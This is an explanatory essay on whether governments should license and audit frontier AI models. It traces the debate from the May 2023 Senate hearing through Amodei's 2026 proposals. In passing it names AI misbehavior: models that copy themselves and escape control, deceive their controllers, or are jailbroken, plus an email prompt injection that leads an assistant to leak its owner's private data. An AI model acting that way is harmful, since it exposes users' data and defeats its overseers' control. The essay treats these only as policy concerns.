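# Would regulating frontier AI help or harm? The debate since the May 2023 Senate hearing

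## The May 2023 Senate hearing and what was proposed there

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so a model that counts as frontier one year can be an ordinary product a few years later. Since 2023, legislators, companies and researchers have disagreed about whether governments should put special rules on developers, the organizations that train these models, and whether those rules would reduce danger or do harm of their own. The dispute took its present shape on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to require licenses for the most powerful models.

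### The models of 2023 and the memory of social media

The models discussed were large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore answer questions, summarize documents or write computer code. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, its most advanced model, in March 2023. According to Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), customers could use GPT-4 through a paid version of ChatGPT or through an interface that let other companies' software send requests to the model, which stayed on servers that OpenAI or its partner Microsoft controlled. Google had a rival chatbot called Bard. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had released a chatbot that became known as Sydney and kept it on the market after it advised a journalist to get a divorce.

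OpenAI voluntarily tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, by Altman's account, and let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, examine whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. The release provoked an open letter calling for a six-month halt to work on anything more powerful, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune (2023) carried on the day of the hearing.

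The senators discussed AI with social media in mind. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, said that Congress had faced the same choice with social media and had failed to act. Their legal concern was Section 230, a provision of a 1996 statute that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Dick Durbin of Illinois described it as breathing space for a young industry and was unhappy with the results. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina gave the example of a mother who asks a platform three times to stop the bullying of her child, gets no response, loses the child to suicide and then cannot sue.

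Altman agreed that nobody should repeat this, but he thought the comparison was misleading because a person uses ChatGPT alone, and a false text does its damage when it spreads elsewhere. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, distinguished reproducing content, as a platform does, from generating it. He thought it was unsettled whether Section 230 covered generated content. Altman said OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection.

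### What the three witnesses asked for

The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records almost three hours of questions to Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. But the witnesses wanted different things, as became clearest when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each of them to name two or three reforms in plain English.

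At the hearing, Sam Altman proposed three measures. The first was a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. The second was a set of safety standards that a model would have to meet before release, based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. The third was independent audits, in which outside experts would say whether a model met those standards.

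The rules would apply only to models above some threshold, and Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman to define it. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computation used to train a model, though the figure would have to change over time and might have to fall as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write. When asked which capabilities he had in mind, he wanted to reply later in writing. After Ossoff insisted, he named the ability to persuade or manipulate people and the ability to help create new biological agents.

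Altman's suggestion of persuasion as a threshold fits badly with what he told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii. He said he did not want licenses for what models could do in 2023, but for models approaching artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for systems that match people across most intellectual work. Marcus had already referred the senators to a study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which writing with an opinionated language model changed users' views. If persuasion is the test, GPT-4 may already have met it. Altman was answering off the cuff and said so, but the exchange shows that a capability threshold leaves a lot undecided until someone specifies a test and a passing score.

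Altman's written testimony was a little softer than his spoken answers. In writing, he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for AI models above a capability threshold, but when he spoke he left out registration, which is a much lighter duty than licensing. The written testimony also asked the government to consider incentives for compliance, published test results, and a process for a broad range of experts to keep the standards up to date.

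Marcus took his model from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medicines before they go on sale. A company that wanted to put an AI product before 100 million people would first have to make a safety case, an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outsiders would check it. A monitoring agency would then follow the product in use and could recall it. He also asked for public money for research on trustworthy AI. What set off his review was the size of the audience. Research could go on, and so could releases to a million people or even ten million, since problems found at that scale would still be containable. (He had signed the pause letter, and told Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, that he had meant it in spirit more than to the letter.)

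But Marcus did not always use audience size as the criterion. The product that frightened him most was Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. Outsiders had built it within weeks of OpenAI opening ChatGPT to plugins. He wanted an external agency to have some assurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such software. Such a rule would apply to hobbyists and small teams as well as to OpenAI.

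Montgomery proposed regulating particular uses of AI rather than licensing the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the uses that could hurt people most. IBM called this precision regulation. Congress would define the high-risk uses, companies would tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and anyone who deployed AI in a high-risk setting would first have to assess its effects, including bias. She said the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, was close to this idea. Existing regulators could handle most of the oversight. Under Graham's questioning she conceded that some tools might need a license, and later she agreed with Cory Booker of New Jersey that one could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

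Hirono argued that rules about uses would do little to regulate the company that trains a model, since the same model can write a joke or material for election fraud. Chris Coons of Delaware added that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed.

The three proposals would cover different systems. A modest program that screens job applicants would fall under Montgomery's rules but probably not the other two. Altman's written proposal covered development as well as release, so a developer would need a license for a very capable model even if it kept the model inside the company. Marcus's review would not begin until the developer wanted to release the model to the public.

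### Doubts in the same room

Kennedy had introduced his question by asking the witnesses to accept three hypotheses for the sake of argument. The first was that many members of Congress do not understand AI. The second was that they might enthusiastically regulate it anyway and do damage. The third was that some "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, deliberately or not, to kill everyone. The second is a reason for restraint in regulating AI, while the third is a reason to regulate it quickly, and people on both sides of the later dispute have had to address both.

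Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who wanted a new agency, asked what could go wrong with one. Altman said regulation might slow American companies so much that China or someone else moved ahead, and it might impose burdens that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't." He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its rules are bent to serve the industry it regulates. He feared that the government would appear to act while little changed and the paperwork kept small competitors out. Montgomery worried that debating a future agency could distract from holding companies responsible for harm they were already doing.

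The best-known objection to Altman's plan came partly from Altman himself. His reply to Booker, who was worried about concentration in the industry, was less reassuring. He said that only a small number of companies would be able to train the most advanced models, and that this had dangers but also benefits, because there would be fewer companies to monitor.

Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, doubted that regulators would be competent. He warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and, above all, scientific expertise. He said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and he named the FDA, which was Marcus's model, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Altman had cited that morning as a precedent for global oversight.

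Hawley did not think an agency would stay independent, because he believed the interests that agencies supervise usually end up controlling them. He proposed instead that Congress create a federal right of action so that anyone harmed by generative AI could sue. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he thought they were too slow, since a case can take a decade, and he saw gaps in the law. For example, it is hard to describe under existing law the harm done by a foreign government that spreads billions of false statements. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit works long before any verdict, and asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion claim.

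### Five legal tools

The speakers moved between several legal tools, sometimes within one answer. The tools differ in who makes the decision and in when it comes.

A license is permission that a developer must hold before training or releasing a model, and the government can withdraw it. Graham's example was the nuclear power plant, which nobody may build without Nuclear Regulatory Commission approval. Registration only requires the developer to tell a public office that the model exists. Hobby drone owners in the United States, for example, register their drones with the federal government, but no official tests whether the drones fly safely.

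In an audit, an outside body checks whether a developer meets a stated standard or keeps to its own published safety plan, much as an accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules. A license can depend on the result, as Altman proposed, or the auditor can publish it and leave customers and courts to draw conclusions. An audit needs a standard to check against, so Altman's third request, for audits, could not work without his second, for standards.

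Disclosure means that the developer publishes facts about a model, such as test results or known weaknesses. Blumenthal compared it to nutrition labels on food. A manufacturer may sell very salty soup as long as the label gives the amount of salt. Liability works through the courts after someone has been harmed. In Graham's example, someone who buys a ladder that breaks can sue the company that made it. The prospect of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to build better ladders, if it expects victims to find the cause, win the case and collect the money.

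### First reactions

Free-market groups immediately criticized the license. Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy organization, argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, published the week of the hearing, that compliance costs would weaken competition and help China catch up. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, told the Washington Examiner that start-ups might have neither the time nor the money for the legal process, and that licenses could severely limit open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and alter.

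The word "moat", meaning whatever protects a business from competitors, came from a Google memo then in circulation, which expressed doubt that the big companies had one against open-source models. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* interpreted Altman's testimony as a request for the protection the memo found missing. The economist Joshua Gans made the argument more carefully. Gans wrote that a license requirement is a classic restriction on entry, and that antitrust law cannot be used against it because the government imposes it. A promising start-up would have to go through licensing or sell itself to a company that already had a license.

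In a reply quoted by the DP Tribune, Altman said rules should begin above a capability threshold and leave alone the open-source models and small start-ups below it. "Regulatory capture is bad," he added. This answers much of the criticism, since many critics wrote as if everyone who built an AI product would need a license. But a start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI at the top would eventually have to cross the threshold. And if the threshold is an amount of computation that falls as methods improve, as Altman had told Ossoff it might, it will move closer to the amount smaller developers use.

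Some critics who wanted more regulation also disliked the license. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Verge that she expected a "superficial checkbox exercise" that would let licensed companies carry on as before and escape real liability. The journalist Will Oremus pointed to an exchange in which Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new system. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send names. In WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, Oremus wondered whether it would still count as capture if Congress simply gave the industry control.

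Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It dealt with systems far beyond those then on sale, and the three thought such systems conceivable within ten years. They proposed an international authority, modeled on the IAEA, with power to inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict releases. Companies could begin by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. They wanted no licenses or audits, which they called burdensome, for systems below a "significant capability threshold", and they thought existing systems posed risks in line with those of other internet technologies.

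Read strictly, this proposal would not have required a license for any model on the market in May 2023, including GPT-4. That weakens the charge that OpenAI wanted immediate protection from small rivals. It also gives some support to the complaint that the plan did nothing about present harms.

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) followed on 25 May. In it, Microsoft president Brad Smith divided the industry into three layers. For applications, the products people use, he mostly wanted agencies and courts to enforce existing law, which is close to Montgomery's position. For highly capable models he wanted new law, licenses and a new agency, which is close to Altman's. For infrastructure, the third layer, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft wanted licenses for the data centers that train and run powerful models. Smith also argued that AI companies should know who is using their most sensitive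 services, just as banks must verify who their customers are. Microsoft ran data centers that would have needed licenses, so the plan would have bound it too, but a company of its size could bear the cost more easily than most competitors.

### The questions that divide the sides

Fuller arguments on both sides followed. For example, Markus Anderljung and others argued in a July 2023 paper for regulating frontier models early, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued the other side in an essay. Many of the later disagreements depend on four questions, all of which the senators had touched on.

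Requiring a license for models above a threshold makes sense only if the threshold separates the dangerous models from the rest. Altman told Senator Ossoff that the threshold could be based on the amount of compute used, a rough measure that was easy to apply, or on a model's capabilities, which would be a better measure but one that nobody had yet written down.

Altman said that the leading companies should bear the cost of regulation. Whether they would depends on where a law sets its threshold, how much compliance costs, and whether newcomers and open-source developers could still afford to develop models near the frontier.

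To be trusted, auditors need enough expertise to understand a model and enough independence to fail it. Blumenthal and Hawley doubted that government bodies would have the expertise or stay independent. Private auditors paid by the developers would face the same doubts.

The hearing also raised the question of whether governments should wait to regulate. Blumenthal wanted rules before the threats became real, while Kennedy feared rules from people who did not yet understand what they were regulating. Altman asked for a system that would be ready before the most capable models arrived. Fortune (2025) reported that when he next testified before Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down.

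## The case for early licensing and audits

Two months after Altman testified, 24 researchers and lawyers made a detailed case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) for governments to regulate frontier models before a serious accident. They thought the models then on sale did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, and they did not claim that those models justified a license. They were worried about the next generation, because nobody could predict which model would be the first to help an amateur make a biological weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks or deceive the people who were supposed to control it.

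For this reason they counted a model as frontier if it *could* have such capabilities, even if nobody had found them yet. They thought a rule that applied only after someone had confirmed the danger would come too late, because of three problems with how these models develop and spread.

### Surprises, misuse and copies

Developers do not fully know what their models can do. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as the developer uses more computation and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Anderljung and his co-authors acknowledged that other researchers dispute these jumps. Their argument does not depend on them, because people keep finding new abilities in models already on sale. Users discovered, for example, that a model solves problems better if they tell it to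 reason step by step. A customer can also fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on specialized data, or connect it to a search engine and other tools. So a model can become more capable after its safety tests, and the range of possible tasks is so large that no developer could test for all of them.

Misuse is also hard to prevent once a model is in use. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an ordinary-looking email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send the attacker its owner's private data. Better engineering may reduce these failures, but some misuse looks like proper use. A company that wants advertising copy and a propagandist who wants disinformation may ask for much the same thing, and the developer cannot see what either will do with the text.

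Finally, a trained model can spread beyond its developer's control. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can afford to misuse a model than to make one. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its language model LLaMA. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Within a week people had posted LLaMA's weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. Marcus had told the senators that an agency should be able to recall a dangerous AI product, but an agency could not recall weights that people had already copied.

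Anderljung and colleagues also gave a weaker example of spreading: Gopher, a language model that Google's DeepMind built about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3 and that did better than GPT-3 on many tests. Gopher shows how fast one rich laboratory can catch up with another, but it is little evidence of how soon a criminal could have such a model. The group warned that its examples were not necessarily typical and that some were harmless or even beneficial.

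The three problems are worse in combination. A developer may release a model without knowing that it has a dangerous ability, a user may find the ability and a way past the safeguards, and by then there may be copies beyond anyone's control. To prevent this, a government has to act before the release, and perhaps before the end of training, since a thief can steal an unreleased model. This is also the group's answer to Montgomery, who wanted to regulate risky uses. A regulator can give rules to hospitals and banks, but criminals and hostile governments, the users who matter most here, will not follow them.

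I think the weak point of this argument is in its own premises.

If nobody can test a model exhaustively, a model that passes its tests may still be dangerous, and a regulator that licenses it based on those tests is vouching for more than it knows. The group also acknowledged that developers had learned a great deal about their models by releasing them to some users first. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, had said that a company must put a model in front of a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. A rule that delays release would also delay this learning. The group proposed repeating the risk assessment whenever important new information appears after release. This can work for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but not for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

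### What the 2023 paper asked for

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to put three things in place. First, experts from industry, government and elsewhere would write safety standards and revise them quickly, and some standards could later become law. Second, regulators would be able to see what developers were doing, through registration, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers. Third, there would be a way to get developers to comply. The options ranged from voluntary certification, which the group expected to be insufficient, to an authority that could punish violations, to a license for releasing a frontier model and potentially for developing one.

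The paper's proposal was more tentative than what Altman told the Senate. He began with the license, while the paper treated it as one option among several and put much of its effort into working out what a license should require. The initial standards were fairly modest. Developers would assess each model's dangerous capabilities and how well they could control it, let outside experts examine it, follow a fixed procedure for deciding on release based on the assessed risk, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. The paper said frontier models would probably need stricter standards in time, such as avoiding large jumps in capability from one generation to the next.

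"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a statute. It also warns that a badly designed regime could stifle innovation and that a slow one could fall behind the technology. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which the rules would have covered. This helps explain why many readers took the paper as the industry's position, despite a note that the listed authors and their employers did not necessarily endorse all of it.

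### Why a careful company would still spend too little

The economic argument for regulation assumes only that a disaster could cost other people more than it costs the company that caused it. The argument applies even if developers are careful and honest. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and the usual example is a factory that pollutes a river.

Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion and its next model might cause a disaster that costs $2 trillion. More testing would cost $1 billion and would reduce the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The testing is worthwhile for society because it prevents an expected loss of $2 billion. But the company cannot lose more than the $200 billion it is worth, so the testing saves it an expected $200 million, and a company that compares only its own costs and benefits will skip the tests.

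Suppose a disaster would cause a total loss of *L*, the company can lose at most *W*, and a safety measure that costs *c* would reduce the probability of the disaster by *p*. Society gains from the measure if *pL* is greater than *c*, but the company gains only if *pW* is greater than *c*. The company therefore has no financial reason to take measures that cost between *pW* and *pL*, even though they are worth taking. The larger the possible disaster relative to the company, the more of these measures there are.

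Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a model for more tests can lose customers to a rival that does not. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, lists both competition that leads companies to skimp on safety and the fact that the rewards of AI go to a few while the risks fall on many as causes of risk.

There is some evidence that this overstates the pressure. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. The rise suggests that investors do not always react badly to caution, though one day's price is weak evidence and the shares had been on the market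 for only 11 days.

The externality also does not show that a license is the right remedy. A tax or compulsory insurance could reduce it too, as could lawsuits if the company can pay the damages. Supporters of licensing must also argue that some of the harm would be irreversible, so paying for it afterwards would not repair it. And they must argue that the developer knows much more about the model than customers or officials do, and will not produce and share the evidence unless a sale depends on it.

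### How a drug gets approved

Both premises have long been familiar in medicine. In the summer of 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. The company's laboratory checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was toxic before the company shipped 633 crates. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people.

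Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an application and no power to check whether the drug worked. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness.

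A company that wants to sell a new drug starts with laboratory and animal tests. It must then apply to the FDA before giving the drug to people, and the agency can stop the trial. Trials usually begin with a few dozen volunteers, mainly to look for harmful effects and a tolerable dose. They expand to perhaps a few hundred patients and then to larger groups, often thousands, in which researchers compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company submits the results to the FDA, whose reviewers decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can withdraw its permission.

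A drug company has to prove its case throughout the approval process, and the FDA can keep a drug off the market without showing that it is dangerous. Licensing AI models would likewise shift the burden of proof to developers. In 2024, a developer in the United States could legally train and release a model of any size unless some other law prohibited it.

The 2024 proposal cites the sulfanilamide story as a reason to act before an AI disaster. But legislators in 1938 knew which test the company had left out, and that test already existed, an advantage that legislators acting before the first AI disaster do not have.

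### Moving the procedure to AI models

*Certified Safe* draws its details less from the FDA than from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft. The regulator and the manufacturer agree on a list of requirements for that design and on how the manufacturer will show that the aircraft meets them.

A developer would need a training authorization before training a model with more than some large amount of computation. The application would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's capabilities would grow during training, and let the regulator verify the agreed safety and security measures. In this respect the plan is stricter than drug regulation, since a drug company needs no comparable permission to make a new molecule in its laboratory. The plan requires permission this early because a model can do harm before anyone sells it,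 if somebody steals it or the developer uses it internally.

The regulator would monitor training, and during that time it and the developer would write a list of requirements, called the certification basis. The developer would plan an experiment for each requirement. One requirement might be that the model gives a person without training in biology no substantial help in making a dangerous virus, and the experiment might compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a deployment card that said how the developer could release it and how to keep it safe afterwards.

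According to the proposal, this could work because developers all train their models in roughly the same way, so one procedure would fit most of them. There would also be few models to examine, because reaching dangerous capabilities takes a very large investment. The proposal also cites the safety of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year.

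That record is impressive, but pilots, air traffic controllers and accident investigators contribute to it along with certification. It also leaves out accidents abroad. In 2018 and 2019, 346 people died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The FAA had certified the model and left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

The proposal lists several of its own weaknesses. A developer might use a model internally without permission. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe to release, or reliable experiments to test each of them. A threshold based on computation may not separate safe models from unsafe ones, and the paperwork may slow American companies down. I think the lack of requirements and experiments is the most serious problem, because without them there is nothing to certify.

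### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that FDA-style approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly if governments simply copied it.

An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A pill contains the same molecule in every pharmacy, but customers fine-tune a model, connect it to tools and build it into other software. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes need a new approval. Reviewing every change would bring the agency more applications than it could handle, but if it reviewed none, the approved version would soon be one that people no longer use.

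The harms of frontier AI are also harder to estimate than the side effects of a drug. Before a trial, doctors do not know how many patients will suffer liver damage, but they know to look for it and how to count it. With frontier AI, experts disagree about which harms are possible, and nobody can reliably estimate their probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk that can be calculated.

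Carpenter and Ezell's third reason is that the harm may spread from one person or system to others. A drug mostly harms the patient who takes it, so a trial on patients can reveal the danger. Most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would never have used the model, so a trial on its users would miss the harm to them. This makes approval harder to carry out, but it also enlarges the externality, which strengthens the case for some kind of regulation.

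The last reason is that responsibility for an AI system is spread across companies. One company may train the model, another fine-tune it, another run it in a data center and another sell the finished product. With a drug, one company usually applies for approval and answers for the product.

Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval altogether. They thought governments could overcome some of the difficulties by learning from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better methods of testing. *Certified Safe* reaches a similar conclusion. Its most urgent recommendations are better evaluations, a first attempt at defining when a model is ready for release, and better ways to track the use of computing power. On both accounts, governments should prepare early but could not responsibly grant FDA-style approvals until the tests improved.

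### Amodei's change of position

Amodei used to share some of these doubts about binding rules, but in 2026 he said it was time for them to be adopted. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that June, he explained why Anthropic had at first asked only for disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Detailed laws, he argued, would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers.

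He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. If a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, he wrote, items that hardly matter may well take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Such a list is harder to change in a law than in a company policy. So in 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that made developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The information would help legislators write more precise rules later.

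Amodei changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he said had shown real risks to cybersecurity, including to banks and critical infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow, perhaps soon. Amodei was describing his own company's product, and a warning that a product is this powerful is also a kind of advertisement. But the claim is at least specific. By his account, a real model now had one of the capabilities that Anderljung's group had listed as a future possibility in 2023.

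Amodei now wanted the government to treat frontier models roughly as the FAA treats aircraft. A qualified outside body would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a public agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report safety incidents promptly. Anthropic published the essay with a draft framework that The Decoder described as aimed primarily at the federal government.

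He limited the power to block to those four risks and asked for safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. He also worried about powerful companies, some of which had captured the state in the past, and cited the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as examples. He thought neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI.

This proposal is in some tension with the rest of the essay. Amodei complained that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wanted regulators to approve drugs faster once AI began to produce better ones. He explained that AI brings new dangers quickly, while in medicine he was more afraid of losing the benefits. These positions are consistent, but an AI regulator would have to work much faster than a drug regulator does. Anderljung's group had found that other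 developers commonly reproduced or improved on a new result within one or two years, so a model that took seven years to approve would be obsolete by the time it was released.

### The November 2026 principles

By the end of November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to intervene earlier. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) named five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower progress across the industry. He still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

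Amodei's proposal would require a developer to complete a risk assessment each time it started training a frontier model or began using one internally, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Government agencies or organizations they license would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. In June Amodei had asked only for government power over deployment. His new position is close to the training authorization in *Certified Safe* and to Altman's 2023 written testimony, which also covered development.

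Internal use matters more now because developers use their models to build the next ones. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. They attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. A regulator who first saw a model just before its sale would miss months in which the developer had already been using it to build its successor.

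For the same reason, Amodei suggested a waiting period before a much more capable model could work on future models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* gives the possible length as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The difference is roughly consistent with the economic argument, since a company can accept a longer delay if the law imposes the same delay on its competitors. Amodei also said that even if most companies behaved safely, a single company that didn't could put the public at risk.

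Amodei also answered the objection, raised by Altman in 2023, that regulation would let China catch up. Stanton reported that Amodei would combine domestic rules with strict controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, a block on China's remote use of data centers, and better protection against model theft. If China gets around these measures, the domestic rules will reduce American developers' lead.

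### Supporters who do not run AI companies

Much of the suspicion about licensing comes from Altman and Amodei asking for it while they run companies that would hold the licenses, but others have asked for it too. *Certified Safe* lists Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, among the public supporters of approval regulation, and cites the framework for an AI law that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023. Both senators had expressed strong doubts about regulatory agencies at the hearing four months earlier.

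Support for outside audits is broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security at the leading companies. Its many co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and several people who had worked on the 2023 paper, among them Anderljung. Some co-authors work for organizations that test AI models and would have more work if audits became compulsory, so they too have an interest in the outcome, though a different one from that of a developer who wants to keep competitors out. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that there has to be AI expertise that the AI companies do not own.

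Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont want to go much further than licensing and have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams reported that Casar repeated the demand on the day Amodei published his principles. Both men consider a license too weak because it would work only if some developer could build such a system safely and a regulator could tell that it had.

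The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports Amodei's principles but doubts that they would bind a company determined to get around them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that the large developers already test their models before release, and that requiring tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He also thinks a company could easily game a required risk report. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another policy for its real decisions. Mowshowitz still wants the audits, and he wants Anthropic to explain how a law could make them effective.

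## The case that regulation would miss the real risks or protect the leading companies

Critics of frontier regulation expect most companies to treat a safety law as Mowshowitz says Anthropic treated California's. The companies would produce whatever documents the law required, and the danger would come from something it did not cover. Many of these critics also expect regulation to give the leading companies an advantage over newcomers, whether or not anyone intends it.

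Either argument can be true without the other, though people often make them together. Suppose a license kept models that help make biological weapons off the market, but only three companies could afford to apply. The license would reduce the danger and still entrench those companies. A duty to post a two-page safety statement that nobody reads would do nothing about the danger, but any start-up could comply in an afternoon. The remedies differ too. A rule that misses the danger needs a better test, while a rule that keeps out newcomers may need only a higher threshold for when it applies or a subsidy for small applicants.

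### Rules that do not fit the harm

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) opens with a scare about amateur biology as a warning to legislators. In 2010 the biologist Craig Venter told a House committee about what he called the first life form to come out of a computer. Commentators feared that amateurs would soon engineer viruses at home, and one article described a hypothetical virus aimed at the president's DNA. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. The story is a weak warning, because unrealized fears in one field are little evidence about the risks in another.

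Guha and colleagues, a group of eleven researchers, mostly lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, had better evidence from a 2023 exercise at MIT. Students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens, and the press coverage added to the calls for restricting or licensing language models. The group then looked through Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers. If an encyclopedia gives as much help as a chatbot, licensing chatbots will do little to prevent pandemics. The group suggested that laboratories and suppliers of biological materials, which will probably always be fewer than copies of open models, might be easier to control.

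They call this a regulatory mismatch, meaning a rule that people obey but that does not reduce the harm it was meant to reduce. The Wikipedia comparison holds only for the chatbots of 2023, and someone would have to repeat it for each new generation. In June 2026, Amodei thought biological risks might come soon. But the method is sound, because what matters is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. *Certified Safe* recommends that developers run much the same comparison before release.

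A law can also miss its goal by leaving out a technical detail. Differential privacy, for example, protects people in a data set by adding random noise to it. If a law requires the method but doesn't specify how much noise, a company can comply by adding almost none. Altman likewise proposed a capability threshold without specifying its level.

The group's other concern is value conflict, where a rule advances one goal but sets back another. To find out whether a system treats racial groups differently, an agency needs data on race, which privacy rules discourage it from collecting. When the White House told federal agencies to check their programs for such differences, 21 of 25 reported problems with data. In frontier regulation, the obvious conflict is between staying ahead of China and making developers slow down for tests. Legislators can choose between these goals or compromise between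 them, but if they promise both in full, whoever enforces the law will have to make that choice.

Guha and colleagues examined the tools that the witnesses had discussed in 2023, apart from liability, and found difficulties with all of them.

| Tool | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Nobody may be able to collect some of the information | Agencies need experts who can check what companies report | The duty may defeat its own purpose or burden some companies more than others |
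| Registration | The criteria may not follow the risk | Agencies face a large volume of entries, evasion and problems of coordination | It may undermine independent evaluation |
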